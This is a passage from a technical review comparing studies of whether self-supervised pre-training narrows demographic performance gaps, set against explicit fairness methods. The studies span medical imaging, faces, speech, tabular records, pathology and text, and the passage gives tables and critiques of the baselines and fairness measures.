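The researchers then trained a linear probe on CheXzero's representations and tested it on 480 X-rays with balanced demographics. It had an AUC of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race. This comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task.

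### CheXzero and a supervised network

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with an ordinary supervised network that was about equally accurate. In identifying MIMIC X-rays with no disease, the supervised network had an AUC of 0.84 and CheXzero had 0.85. CheXzero consistently had smaller gaps across attributes and tasks on MIMIC test X-rays, but the supervised network generally had smaller gaps on the four outside datasets.

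The MIMIC result is some of the best evidence for implicit mitigation, since lower overall accuracy cannot explain it. But it does not isolate the effect of learning without labels, because the two models had different architectures and CheXzero started from CLIP weights already pre-trained on pictures and captions.

CheXzero used no diagnostic labels, but it also learned from human judgements, in the form of radiologists' reports. If radiologists mention a disease less often for one group, a model trained on their reports can learn the same bias. Software extracted the MIMIC labels from written reports too, so the test labels could share the bias and hide it. Doctors labelled the X-rays directly for VinDr and part of CheXpert and PadChest.

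Because the researchers used CheXzero without fine-tuning, their comparison mainly tests the first half of the 2024 claim, that pre-training itself removes bias. If pre-training did this reliably, the advantage should have carried over to other hospitals.

### Photographs from ImageNet and Instagram

An older study, *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), helps separate the effect of training without labels from the effect of the pictures used. Goyal, Duval and colleagues trained networks on a billion random public Instagram pictures. Their self-supervised method groups pictures into clusters and teaches the network to predict the cluster of one altered copy of a picture from another copy. They also trained the same network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that mostly show objects, once with labels and once without.

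One test checked whether a face and the most similar face in a separate collection of 24,108 pictures belonged to people of the same gender.

| Pre-training | Correct for women | Correct for men | Gender gap | Skin-tone gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24 points | 8 points |
| ImageNet, without labels | 62.1% | 93.0% | 31 points | 11 points |
| Instagram, without labels | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9 points | 7 points |
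| Instagram, without labels, larger network | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2 points | 3 points |

Pre-training without labels on the same ImageNet pictures widened both gaps, but switching to Instagram pictures narrowed them. Goyal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the Instagram pictures and the size of the largest network. They had no comparison with a supervised model trained on the Instagram pictures, which might have done as well.

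Representations also score higher on this test when they encode gender, which many fairness methods try to remove. If a representation contained no information about gender, the search would find a face of the same gender only about half the time for both women and men. The largest network narrowed the gap by encoding gender well for both.

Pre-training without labels did better in a second test. The researchers fine-tuned each network to name what pictures show, then counted how often it described people with words such as "ape" or "swine". The network pre-trained on ImageNet with labels did this for 1.8% to 6.0% of people, depending on their gender and skin tone. For the network pre-trained on the same pictures without labels, the range was 0.1% to 0.3%.

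The third test used household objects from around the world. Compared with supervised ImageNet training, Instagram pre-training raised accuracy from 48% to 60% for low-income homes and from 78% to 86% for high-income homes. The gap between the two groups narrowed by only about three points.

### Skin lesions and retinal images

In *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, Seth and Pai (2024) compared six self-supervised methods with supervised networks on two collections of medical skin images. They concluded that pre-training improves performance but reduces fairness. Average AUC rose by 0.065 with the four methods that compare altered copies of an image and by 0.037 with the two that use masked prediction.

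The loss of fairness is harder to find in their results. They measured demographic parity across skin types as the difference between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. This difference grew by 0.010 with the first set of methods and shrank by 0.012 with masked prediction. Both changes are small compared with the variation between setups (0.030 and 0.024). The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest moved closer to parity in both cases. Demographic parity is also a questionable target here, since some skin conditions may be more common in some skin types.

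Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, found smaller group gaps after pre-training, but only with enough labels. They fine-tuned RETFound to detect diabetic eye disease in Brazilian patients. RETFound had been pre-trained by masked prediction on 904,170 photographs of the retina, none of them from South America. The baseline was the same architecture trained from scratch.

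| Share of training images used | RETFound AUC | Baseline AUC | RETFound age gap | Baseline age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.917 | 0.653 | 0.075 | 0.223 |
| 75% | 0.865 | 0.631 | 0.164 | 0.342 |
| 25% | 0.689 | 0.607 | 0.240 | 0.085 |
| 10% | 0.536 | 0.567 | 0.088 | 0.077 |

(The age gap is the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four age groups.)

With all the training images, RETFound also had a smaller gap between men and women than the baseline, 0.041 against 0.118. Its AUC was at least 0.85 for every age group, while the baseline's was below 0.6 for its worst age group, so RETFound did not narrow the gap by performing worse on the better-served group.

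The baseline was weak, though, because the full training set had only about 850 images, far too few for such a large network to learn much from scratch. *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised networks pre-trained on everyday photographs largely matched RETFound in detecting eye diseases, although RETFound did better with 100 or fewer images per class. A stronger baseline in Brazil might also have had smaller gaps.

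### Speech recognition

Recent studies of speech recognition give little evidence that unsupervised pre-training generally improves fairness. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on recordings of people in the US reading the same set of sentences. The systems included wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised model fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks, and Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech.

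| | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, Black speakers | 41.6% | 10.2% |
| Word error rate, white speakers | 26.3% | 9.4% |
| Word error rate, Asian speakers | 28.7% | 3.3% |
| Highest group's rate divided by lowest | 1.58 | 3.13 |
| Highest group's rate minus lowest | 15.3 points | 6.9 points |

Of the nine systems, wav2vec 2.0 had the smallest ratio between ethnic groups, but it was much less accurate than Whisper for every group. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity". Because the training data differed so much, the comparison shows little about the effect of self-supervision.

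In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained a simple speech recogniser on each layer of seven self-supervised encoders and of Whisper's encoder, which learned from transcripts. In all eight, layers with fewer recognition errors overall generally had larger gaps between groups, with the worst results for children and non-native speakers. Fine-tuning the self-supervised encoders for speech recognition reduced errors but hardly changed the gaps.

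Herron and colleagues concluded that pre-training builds in bias that is hard to remove. The similar pattern in Whisper suggests that self-supervision is not the specific cause. An encoder pre-trained only on French also did worse for non-native English speakers, so some of the difficulty may come from the recordings.

Unlabelled speech can also help. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) compares a supervised system with a semi-supervised one that was also trained on additional recordings. The relative gap between ethnic groups was 56% in the supervised system and 31% in the semi-supervised one. The gaps for age, gender and language background were also smaller, but the gap between geographic groups rose from 31% to 38%. The semi-supervised system had more training data, and semi-supervised learning differs from self-supervised pre-training, so the result only loosely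 supports the 2024 claim.

### The comparisons side by side

The table includes two earlier examples, on text and electrocardiograms.

| Study | Data | Pre-training | Baseline | Measure | Gap after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-rays, same hospital | Matching images with reports | Supervised network with similar AUC | Underdiagnosis | Smaller |
| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-rays, other hospitals | Matching images with reports | Same supervised network | Underdiagnosis | Generally larger |
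| Goyal and colleagues | Faces | Clustering, on ImageNet | Same network, ImageNet labels | Accuracy of gender matching | Larger |
| Goyal and colleagues | Faces | Clustering, on Instagram | Same network, ImageNet labels | Accuracy of gender matching | Smaller |
| Seth and Pai | Skin images | Six methods | Supervised networks | Demographic parity | Mixed |
| Queiroz and colleagues | Retinal photographs | Masked prediction | Same architecture from scratch | AUC by age | Smaller with all the training images, larger with a quarter |
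| Ginjala and colleagues | Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Word error rate by ethnicity | Smaller as a ratio, larger as a difference |
| Herron and colleagues | Speech | Seven encoders | Whisper's encoder | Word error rate by speaker group | Similar pattern |
| Steed and colleagues | Online biographies | Filling in hidden words | Same network from random weights | True-positive rate by gender | Similar |
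| *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* | Electrocardiograms | Self-supervised | Supervised model | Performance by race | Smaller, but less accurate for every group |

### The make-up of the pre-training data

The ImageNet and Instagram results suggest that the pre-training data affect gaps, and a retinal study tested this more directly. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to train two models on 904,170 images each. One model's images came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the other's came from a diabetes programme in Shanghai, where the patients were much younger.

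| Age | Share of London images | Share of Shanghai images | Shanghai model's AUC minus London model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% | +0.073 |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% | Similar |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% | −0.047 |

(The AUC differences are for detecting diabetic eye disease with a linear probe.)

Each model did better on the age group that was more common in its pre-training data. This pattern did not hold for sex or ethnicity. In one test of diabetic swelling in the retina, the Shanghai model had an AUC 0.111 higher than the London model for white patients, although all the Shanghai patients were Chinese. Zhou and colleagues suggest that age matters more because it changes the retina's appearance more than sex or ethnicity does.

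The researchers then replaced about a third of the London images with 300,000 synthetic images of young people's eyes. The new model detected diabetic eye disease better in young patients, and its overall performance changed little. Because the replacement was meant to correct for age, it is closer to an explicit pre-processing method than to implicit mitigation.

Gaps can arise between types of equipment as well as between demographic groups. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the main gaps in a pre-trained model of brain scans were between makes of scanner, and that one make dominated the pre-training data. For wearable devices, *OpenMHC* (2026) reports that how much pre-training improves accuracy depends on the people in the pre-training data and the resolution of the measurements. It also cautions that the best model overall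 may not be best for every demographic group.

### New hospitals and new labels

A change of hospital may explain why CheXzero lost its advantage. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and rates of disease, so patterns a model learned from one hospital's reports may not hold at another. RETFound was also tested on a new population, in Brazil, and still had smaller gaps than its baseline, but it had been fine-tuned on Brazilian labels. In the London and Shanghai study, the two models performed equally well on Shanghai patients after training on local labels. Training on labels from the new hospital may therefore reduce the problem, although none of these studies tried this with CheXzero.

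The number of labels also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pre-trained models on X-rays from either younger or older patients. As they increased the number of positive examples from 100 to 500, training on younger patients became relatively more effective for a specialist X-ray model and relatively less effective for a general image model. They did not repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance, but the opposite shifts are still a reason not to generalise from one model and one amount of labelled data.

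### The choice of measure

Some disagreements come from measuring the gap in different ways. In the skin study, the difference between groups' rates could grow while their ratio moved closer to parity. For example, suppose a model's rate of positive predictions rises from 1% to 3% in one group and from 8% to 11% in another. The difference grows from 7 to 8 points, but the ratio improves from 0.13 to 0.27. Similarly, in the speech results, wav2vec 2.0 looks fairer than Whisper when the gap is measured as a ratio but less fair when it is measured as a difference.

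A significance test can also miss the gap that matters. *Assessment of demographic bias in retinal age prediction machine learning models* (Nielsen, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports results from RETFound fine-tuned to estimate people's ages. The model's average error was 0.11 years larger for women than for men when it used retinal photographs, and 0.56 years larger for men than for women when it used cross-sectional scans. The test found a significant sex difference only with photographs, because it compared how far the model tended to overestimate or underestimate age, not the size of its errors.

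Even measures with the same name can differ. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for retinal models, defines the equalized odds gap as the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, whereas Zhang and Zhou added the two gaps. For the loan model described earlier, the first definition gives a gap of 20 points and the second gives 23.3.

### Gaps at different levels of accuracy

As with the depression data, gaps in AUC can shrink as a model gets closer to guessing, but they also disappear in a perfect model, so they can be large only between these extremes. RETFound's age gap in Brazil fits this pattern. It was 0.088 when the model was close to guessing, 0.240 at an AUC of 0.689, and 0.075 at an AUC of 0.917.

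Comparing the models at similar accuracy removes the apparent benefit for age. RETFound with a quarter of the training images had an AUC of 0.689 and an age gap of 0.240, while the baseline with all the training images had an AUC of 0.653 and an age gap of 0.223. RETFound still had the smaller gap for sex, at less than 0.001 compared with 0.118 for the baseline. These figures come from a test set of about 425 images, so they could change considerably with different patients.

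Ginjala and colleagues showed directly that accuracy affects the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates. When they blanked out 30% of each recording, the ratio shrank in all nine systems. The systems looked fairer on this measure because they had become much less accurate for every group.

Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a supervised network with almost the same AUC as CheXzero. But they matched the models on MIMIC, and two models that are equally accurate at one hospital may differ in accuracy at another. Such a difference could explain some of the reversal on outside data.

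## Results against explicit fairness methods

Most of the comparisons that Yfantidou and colleagues called for have come from researchers testing a new fairness method against a baseline of plain pre-training. Plain pre-training usually left larger gaps than the explicit method. Adding a fairness term to pre-training often narrowed the gaps further but sometimes reduced accuracy. Few of these researchers fine-tuned the encoder afterwards, so their results mainly bear on the first half of the 2024 claim.

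### Spreading out each group

Self-supervised training has to stop the encoder from giving every input the same representation. Contrastive learning does this by pushing different inputs apart. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, start from another approach, which compares the representations as a whole with a target, such as an even spread over a sphere:

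loss = (1 − λ) × difference between altered copies + λ × distance from the target.

A target for the whole dataset does not limit where each group goes. Suppose half the people are men and the target is an even spread around a circle. The encoder could spread the men evenly over the left half and the women evenly over the right. Together they would cover the circle evenly, so the second term would be zero, but anyone could read a person's sex from their position.

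Nicollier and colleagues therefore apply the target to each group separately. The men alone must cover the whole circle evenly, and so must the women. The researchers prove that this makes the representation independent of the group. Let Z be a person's representation, G their group and T(R) the share of the target that lies in a region R. If every group matches the target, then

P(Z in R | G = g) = T(R), for every group g.

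Averaging over the groups also gives P(Z in R) = T(R). Knowing someone's group therefore does not change the probability that their representation falls in any region, so the representation is independent of the group.

The proof assumes a perfect match and unlimited data. In practice, a training batch may contain only a few people from a small group, so the researchers mix the two kinds of target:

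λ × [(1 − α) × distance within groups + α × distance overall].

Unlike plain self-supervised training, this method needs to know everyone's group. It does not need their outcomes.

Independence guarantees demographic parity, but the researchers measured equalized odds, which generally conflicts with demographic parity when outcome rates differ between groups. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men have a positive label, and a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f for both groups. It gives positive predictions to 0.7t + 0.3f of the women and 0.3t + 0.7f of the men. Demographic parity requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if t = f, and then the classifier is no better than guessing.

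The method did not reach full independence in practice. In a test with handwritten digits on backgrounds of two colours, when the target applied only to the whole dataset, a simple classifier could identify the background from the representation every time. With a target for each group, the classifier was right 74% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

A 2022 method called FSCL† partly addresses bias by changing contrastive learning. When the encoder matches two copies of a record, all the other candidates come from that record's group. Encoding the group then doesn't help distinguish the match from the other candidates, so the loss no longer rewards it. Nicollier and colleagues show that FSCL† is a special case of their approach.

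### Celebrities and waterbirds

The researchers compared these methods on photographs. On CelebA, they predicted whether a celebrity was labeled "attractive" or "big nose" and measured gaps between men and women. On Waterbirds, they predicted the type of bird and used the background in place of a protected attribute. For the self-supervised methods, they froze the encoder after training and fitted a simple classifier to the labels.

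| Training | Attractive: gap | Attractive: accuracy | Big nose: gap | Big nose: accuracy | Waterbirds: gap | Waterbirds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 21.4 | 82.4% | 24.6 | 84.4% | 33.8 | 83.8% |
| Labels and a fairness method (FSCL+) | 16.6 | 82.5% | 12.4 | 83.6% | 34.3 | 79.4% |
| Plain self-supervised (LeJEPA) | 50.4 | 75.9% | 24.7 | 79.7% | 71.8 | 60.9% |
| Plain self-supervised (even spread overall) | 31.4 | 80.1% | 27.0 | 82.2% | 52.6 | 73.4% |
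| Contrastive within groups (FSCL†) | 20.4 | 80.4% | 19.1 | 82.3% | 47.2 | 74.2% |
| Penalty on similarity within groups (EnD-SSL) | 6.0 | 63.8% | 0.1 | 78.8% | 26.2 | 71.1% |
| Even spread within groups | 6.5 | 75.7% | 3.6 | 81.5% | 8.1 | 78.3% |

(Gaps are in equalized odds, in percentage points.)

Plain self-supervised training had larger gaps than training on labels alone, although on the "big nose" task the difference was within the variation between runs. A third plain version, with a different target, had a gap of 32.0 points and an accuracy of 80.2% on the "attractive" task. The supervised fairness method, FSCL+, had smaller gaps and higher accuracy than plain self-supervised training on all three tasks.

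Spreading out each group produced much smaller gaps than FSCL+ did, but was 6.8 points less accurate on the "attractive" task. Which is better depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up for smaller gaps. FSCL† had a gap about a third smaller than the plain version with an even spread overall, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

One of the smallest gaps in the table is probably meaningless. EnD-SSL had a gap of 0.1 points when predicting big noses, and its accuracy was the same to one decimal place in every run. A classifier that almost never predicted a big nose would produce that pattern, and it would treat men and women equally only because it missed nearly all the big noses in both groups.

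The experiment tests pre-training only loosely, because the encoders started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The encoders also stayed frozen, so the experiment does not test fine-tuning. Zhang and Zhou found that ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the benefit of an earlier fairness penalty, and the same could happen here. The "attractive" label records an opinion, so label bias could distort the measured gaps.

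### A gap that grew during training

Nicollier and colleagues also trained an encoder on CelebA from random starting weights, with the target for each group in place throughout. They tracked accuracy and the gap between men and women on the "attractive" task during training.

| Passes through the data | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 72.0% | 3.2 points |
| 75 | 72.1% | 7.3 points |
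| 200 | 75.8% | 31.7 points |

By the end, the gap was as large as the one left by plain self-supervised training in the main experiment, even though the loss had included a fairness term from the start. The researchers suggest that the projection head may explain this. The fairness term acts on the head's output, but the developer then discards the head, and the classifier uses the encoder's representation. Chen and colleagues' encoder had similarly retained information about rotation.

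An explicit fairness term in pre-training can therefore fail the gap test. A developer would have to stop training early to get the small gap, and choosing when to stop requires a validation set with people's groups and outcomes. Studies that measure fairness only once can miss the effect of stopping at a different point. Yfantidou and colleagues pre-trained for 200 passes and compared the models after fine-tuning, so they could not have seen whether stopping earlier or later would have changed how the models ranked.

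A developer can partly control the trade-off between accuracy and the gap through the method's settings, λ and α. In 25 combinations, each tried with one random seed, weak settings kept accuracy near 80% but left gaps above 24 points. The smallest gap was 1.9 points, at 73.4% accuracy, and another setting produced a gap of 5.5 points at 76.2%. The trade-off did not always hold. At one value of λ, shifting a quarter of the weight from the group targets to the overall target raised accuracy and narrowed the gap.

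Protecting two attributes was harder than protecting one. When the researchers applied the method to sex alone, the gap between men and women fell from 31.2 points to 6.4, but the gap between younger and older people fell only from 20.1 to 17.9. When they matched all four combinations of sex and age, the sex gap was 13.3 points and the age gap was 11.5. This narrowed the age gap further but lost about a quarter of the improvement for sex. Each extra binary attribute doubles the number of combinations, so small groups would soon have too few people to match reliably.

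### The intensive-care task again

Cheong and colleagues returned to the task from the 2024 study, predicting deaths in intensive care from MIMIC records. They split each record's inputs into two parts and trained encoders to give the parts similar representations. Their method, FairSSL, aligns the parts within each patient or across patients to make the representation depend less on personal characteristics. They designed FairSSL to reduce gaps between groups, although the label-shuffling test would not detect it because its loss contains no protected attribute.

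The fairness score combines four ratios between groups and equals 1 at parity. The best version of FairSSL scored 0.95. SimCLR, the contrastive method that Yfantidou and colleagues had used, scored 0.94 with no fairness method. Of all the results here, this comes closest to showing that plain pre-training can replace an explicit fairness method on the task that prompted the claim.

But SimCLR's result did not extend to self-supervised training in general. Six other plain methods scored between 0.41 and 0.88 on the same records. The predictions were also poor. SimCLR had an F1 score of 0.18 and the best FairSSL version had 0.27. Since 19% of patients in this dataset died, a model that predicted death for everyone would score 0.32. Cheong and colleagues included no purely supervised model in this comparison, so it cannot show whether pre-training narrowed the gap.

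The study did include supervised models on D-Vlog, a set of 961 video blogs for detecting depression. The table gives the study's ratio for equalized odds, which is 1 at parity.

| D-Vlog | Equalized odds ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven supervised models | 0.71–1.62 | 57–67% |
| Seven plain self-supervised models | 1.64–6.64 | 57–64% |
| Four versions of FairSSL | 0.55–1.00 | 57–60% |

Every plain self-supervised model was further from parity than every supervised one. FairSSL corrected this, but one version may have done so by labelling everyone as depressed. That version had a ratio of 1.00, an accuracy of 58% and an F1 score of 0.73. Labelling everyone as depressed would produce the same scores, because 58% of the blogs come from people with depression.

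On chest X-rays, the fairness method FairSSL made almost no difference to the results for race. Its combined scores across racial groups were 0.78 to 0.79, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for the plain methods.

### Income, credit and health records

Tables of personal records have long been the standard test for explicit fairness methods, so they suit a comparison with pre-training. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on three datasets, where the tasks are to predict high income, whether someone is a good credit risk, and a health index linked to the risk of death. It measures demographic parity gaps by sex for income and by age for the other two.

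The two unsupervised pre-training methods were SCARF, a contrastive method that replaces 60% of a record's inputs with values from other people's records, and VIME, a form of masked prediction. FCRL, CVIB and adversarial forgetting are explicit fairness methods that learn fair representations.

| Method | Income: gap | Income: accuracy | Credit: gap | Credit: accuracy | Health: gap | Health: accuracy |
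|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 18.6 | 84.5% | 31.3 | 78.5% | 64.7 | 84.6% |
| SCARF | 18.5 | 82.1% | 18.6 | 73.0% | 64.4 | 77.1% |
| VIME | 17.8 | 84.5% | 4.8 | 78.0% | 61.9 | 84.2% |
| Adversarial forgetting | 16.4 | 84.1% | 9.6 | 68.0% | 57.3 | 81.7% |
| FCRL | 16.0 | 83.3% | 10.4 | 72.4% | 44.1 | 78.3% |
| CVIB | 13.5 | 81.3% | 2.4 | 69.5% | 49.8 | 78.9% |
| FairContrast, supervised | 2.6 | 84.4% | 1.0 | 78.0% | 41.4 | 84.3% |

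(Gaps are in percentage points.)

On income and health, plain pre-training left the gaps almost as large as in the ordinary network. On credit, however, VIME cut the gap from 31.3 points to 4.8 while losing only half a point of accuracy, and it beat two of the three methods for learning fair representations on both measures. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, so a few decisions could move the gap by several points. Even if the effect is real, a developer could not have predicted from VIME itself that it would appear for credit but not for income.

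FairContrast changes which records the encoder learns to represent similarly. It pairs each person from the advantaged group who has a good outcome with someone from the disadvantaged group who also has one, such as a high-earning man with a high-earning woman. Everyone else is paired with someone from the same group who has the same outcome. Even the version that Tayebi and colleagues call unsupervised uses groups and outcomes to make these pairs. Its gaps were 12.0, 3.0 and 44.1 points.

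Their theoretical explanation contains an apparent sign error. Let Z be the representation, Y the outcome, S the group and π the share of pairs that cross groups. They derive that the information two paired representations share is

I(Z; Z⁺) = I(Z; Y) + (1 − π) × I(Z; S | Y),

where Z⁺ is the partner's representation. They then conclude that contrastive training, which increases the left-hand side, penalises group information. With a plus sign, it rewards that information, though less as π grows. The method can still work, because pairs that cross groups remove the reward and the classification loss supplies no replacement when group adds nothing to the prediction. But the equation describes a weaker incentive to encode the group, not the active penalty that an adversarial method has.

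*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) adds a fairness penalty to pre-training. Its model, FairTFM, takes a table of people with known outcomes as input and predicts the outcomes of new people without changing its weights. It is pre-trained on synthetic tables, each with a randomly chosen column as the protected attribute. The penalty uses an adversary that tries to predict that column from the model's representation. A bank could later mark sex as the protected column without retraining the model. The synthetic tables include outcomes, so this is not pre-training on unlabelled data, but it shows what a fairness term can add to pre-training.

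The researchers also trained a plain model, nanoTabPFN, with the same network design, synthetic data and training budget as FairTFM. FairTFM had smaller gaps from early in training to the end. Only the fairness components differed, so this comparison isolates their effect. In 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys, FairTFM's gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of the strongest plain foundation model, and its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. The two most accurate plain models were also among the least fair, so better pre-training alone had not closed the gaps.

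Kenfack and colleagues then tried to predict sex, race and age from the original inputs and from each model's representations of people in Alabama.

| | AUC for the protected attribute |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.783 |
| Plain pre-training | 0.746 |
| FairTFM, strongest penalty | 0.542 |

Unlike Askari and Golnari's probes, this test includes a comparison with the original inputs. Plain pre-training removed little information, if any, since the drop of 0.037 is smaller than the variation across attributes and runs (0.10). The explicit penalty removed nearly all the information that the classifier could find. With a milder penalty, the representation still predicted income with an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.834 for the original inputs.

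FairTFM did not beat every explicit method that starts from scratch. On income in Alabama, it matched or improved on the reductions approach for equalized odds by sex, but the reductions approach did better by age. On 12 tasks from other sources, the reductions approach lowered the AUC of a standard tree-based model from 0.803 to about 0.70. FairTFM with a mild penalty kept an AUC of 0.803 and had gaps 20% to 33% smaller than the reductions models. Part of that difference in AUC may arise because the reductions approach chooses among classifiers at random, which ranks people less finely than a single score does. Another explicit method, a pre-processing method called Correlation Remover, made gaps between men and women much worse.

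### Pathology slides

Vaidya and colleagues (2024) studied models that diagnose cancer from images of tissue. They used data from their own hospitals' patients and from two public collections, the Cancer Genome Atlas and the EBRAINS brain tumour atlas. Both collections contain mostly white patients, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI*. The models performed differently by race, insurance type and age. Standard bias-mitigation methods helped only marginally, whereas self-supervised foundation models narrowed the differences more. One of the researchers said in a statement published by Healthcare in Europe that the foundation models could also "enhance accuracy", so the differences probably didn't narrow just because the models became less accurate for the groups with the best results.

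This is evidence that a better encoder can do more for fairness than adding a fairness method to a weaker one, but not that training without labels was the reason. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* attributes the improvement to "larger" foundation models that capture richer detail. Such models also tend to learn from many more images, and the mix of patients in those images can change the gaps between groups by itself, as it did with the London and Shanghai retinal models. A supervised encoder of the same size, trained on the same slides, might have done just as well. The foundation models only partly reduced the disparities, so adding an explicit fairness method might reduce them further.

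Lin and colleagues (2025) got a much larger effect from a fairness method. They tested four pathology models whose accuracy in detecting and distinguishing cancers varied with patients' self-reported gender, race and age. The models could infer demographic information from the slides. The researchers then applied FAIR-Path, which uses contrastive learning to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups. It reduced these disparities in accuracy by about 88%.

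FAIR-Path shares a technique with the 2024 study but has a different objective. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) classes it as fairness-aware supervised contrastive learning, so diagnoses help determine which slides the model learns to represent similarly. Harvard Medical School describes the four original models as trained on annotated slides, but their encoders could still have been pre-trained without labels, as is common in pathology. The 88% result is therefore good evidence that an explicit method can help, but it does not measure how much such a method adds to self-supervised pre-training.

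FAIR-Path suggests that the choice of fairness method matters as well as the choice of encoder, so it is risky to generalise about "standard mitigation" from the 2024 study. A developer who had tried only the methods that helped marginally in that study might have concluded that pathology needed better encoders and not fairness methods.

### Adversarial training on heart ultrasounds

Adding an explicit fairness method to a pre-trained model does not always work. In *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025) began with EchoPrime, a foundation model trained to match over 12 million heart ultrasound videos with written reports. They trained a second encoder to combine the videos from an examination, typically about 41, into one representation, and added adversaries trained to predict the patient's sex and race from it. They then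 fitted simple classifiers for 21 heart conditions and measurements.

| Weight on the adversaries | Diagnosis | Predicting sex | Predicting race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average AUC 8.4 points above EchoPrime alone | Easier than with EchoPrime alone | Easier than with EchoPrime alone |
| 0.1 | 9.0 points above EchoPrime alone | No significant change from weight 0 | No significant change from weight 0 |
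| Higher, up to 1 | Progressively worse | Somewhat harder | No clear change |

Without the adversaries, the new encoder was better at diagnosis and made sex and race easier to predict. The adversaries made sex somewhat harder to predict, but only at weights that damaged diagnosis. Race stayed about as easy to predict at every weight.

The performance gaps did not close either. Diagnostic accuracy differed between racial groups (p = 0.001), and Tohyama and colleagues found no sign that the new encoder or mild adversarial training had changed those differences (p = 0.622). A high p-value does not prove that there was no effect, but accuracy rose by similar amounts in every group, so the more accurate encoder did not narrow the gaps, in contrast to the pathology result.

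The adversaries used gradient reversal, the same technique that removed most group information in FairTFM. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Kenfack and colleagues could generate as many synthetic tables as they needed, but the ultrasound encoder learned from about 3,000 examinations, perhaps 500 to 600 of them of Black patients. With so few examples, an adversary may not learn enough about race to guide the encoder. Signs of race could also overlap with signs of heart disease, in which case removing them would harm diagnosis. The researchers tested neither explanation.

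### Reweighting a pre-trained text model

Reweighting is simpler because a developer can apply it during fine-tuning without changing the encoder's design. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained language models to detect text that attacks or stereotypes people. The researchers gave more weight to rarely targeted characteristics, such as physical appearance, and balanced harmful and harmless text. Their study combined 12 datasets and covered nine characteristics.

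| Model | Harmful text missed, ordinary loss | Harmful text missed, reweighted | Harmless text flagged, ordinary loss | Harmless text flagged, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 9.7% | 3.3% | 22.1% | 32.5% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 7.5% | 4.7% | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-2-large | 11.0% | 2.9% | 29.5% | 55.0% |

The gaps between characteristics followed a similar pattern. Reweighting narrowed the differences in how often the models missed harmful text, but it could slightly widen the differences in how often they flagged harmless text. In the better models, the share of harmful text missed still differed by about 20 points between the best-served and worst-served characteristics.

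Reweighting also failed to protect combinations of attributes. The reweighted RoBERTa-large's miss rate for text that targeted both gender and sexual orientation differed by about 44 points from its rate for text that targeted only one of them. Majumdar and colleagues found smaller gaps in some much larger models prompted with examples.

The groups in this study are the people a text targets, not the people who wrote it or who are affected by a decision. The study is still useful evidence about the 2024 parallel, because its models were all pre-trained without labels and then fine-tuned. If that recipe already reduced bias the way a fairness method does, reweighting should have had little left to correct.

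### Replacing fairness methods or adding to them

A few results support replacing explicit methods with plain pre-training: SimCLR on intensive-care records, VIME on credit and the foundation models in pathology. In the first two cases, similar or identical methods performed badly on other data, or other self-supervised methods performed badly on the same data. A developer could find such a benefit by measuring it but could not have predicted it, so it fails the control test. *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* (2026) similarly concludes that, in medicine, self-supervised objectives do not eliminate bias and may amplify it. It adds that many studies report only overall performance, which would hide either effect.

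The pathology result supports the more modest claim that a fairness method can work only with the information the encoder captures. If an encoder misses the signs of a disease in one group, reweighting that group's patients will not recover those signs, but a better encoder might, so improving the encoder could reasonably come first. In the heart ultrasound study, a large improvement in diagnosis left the racial differences unchanged, so a developer would still need to measure the gaps afterwards.

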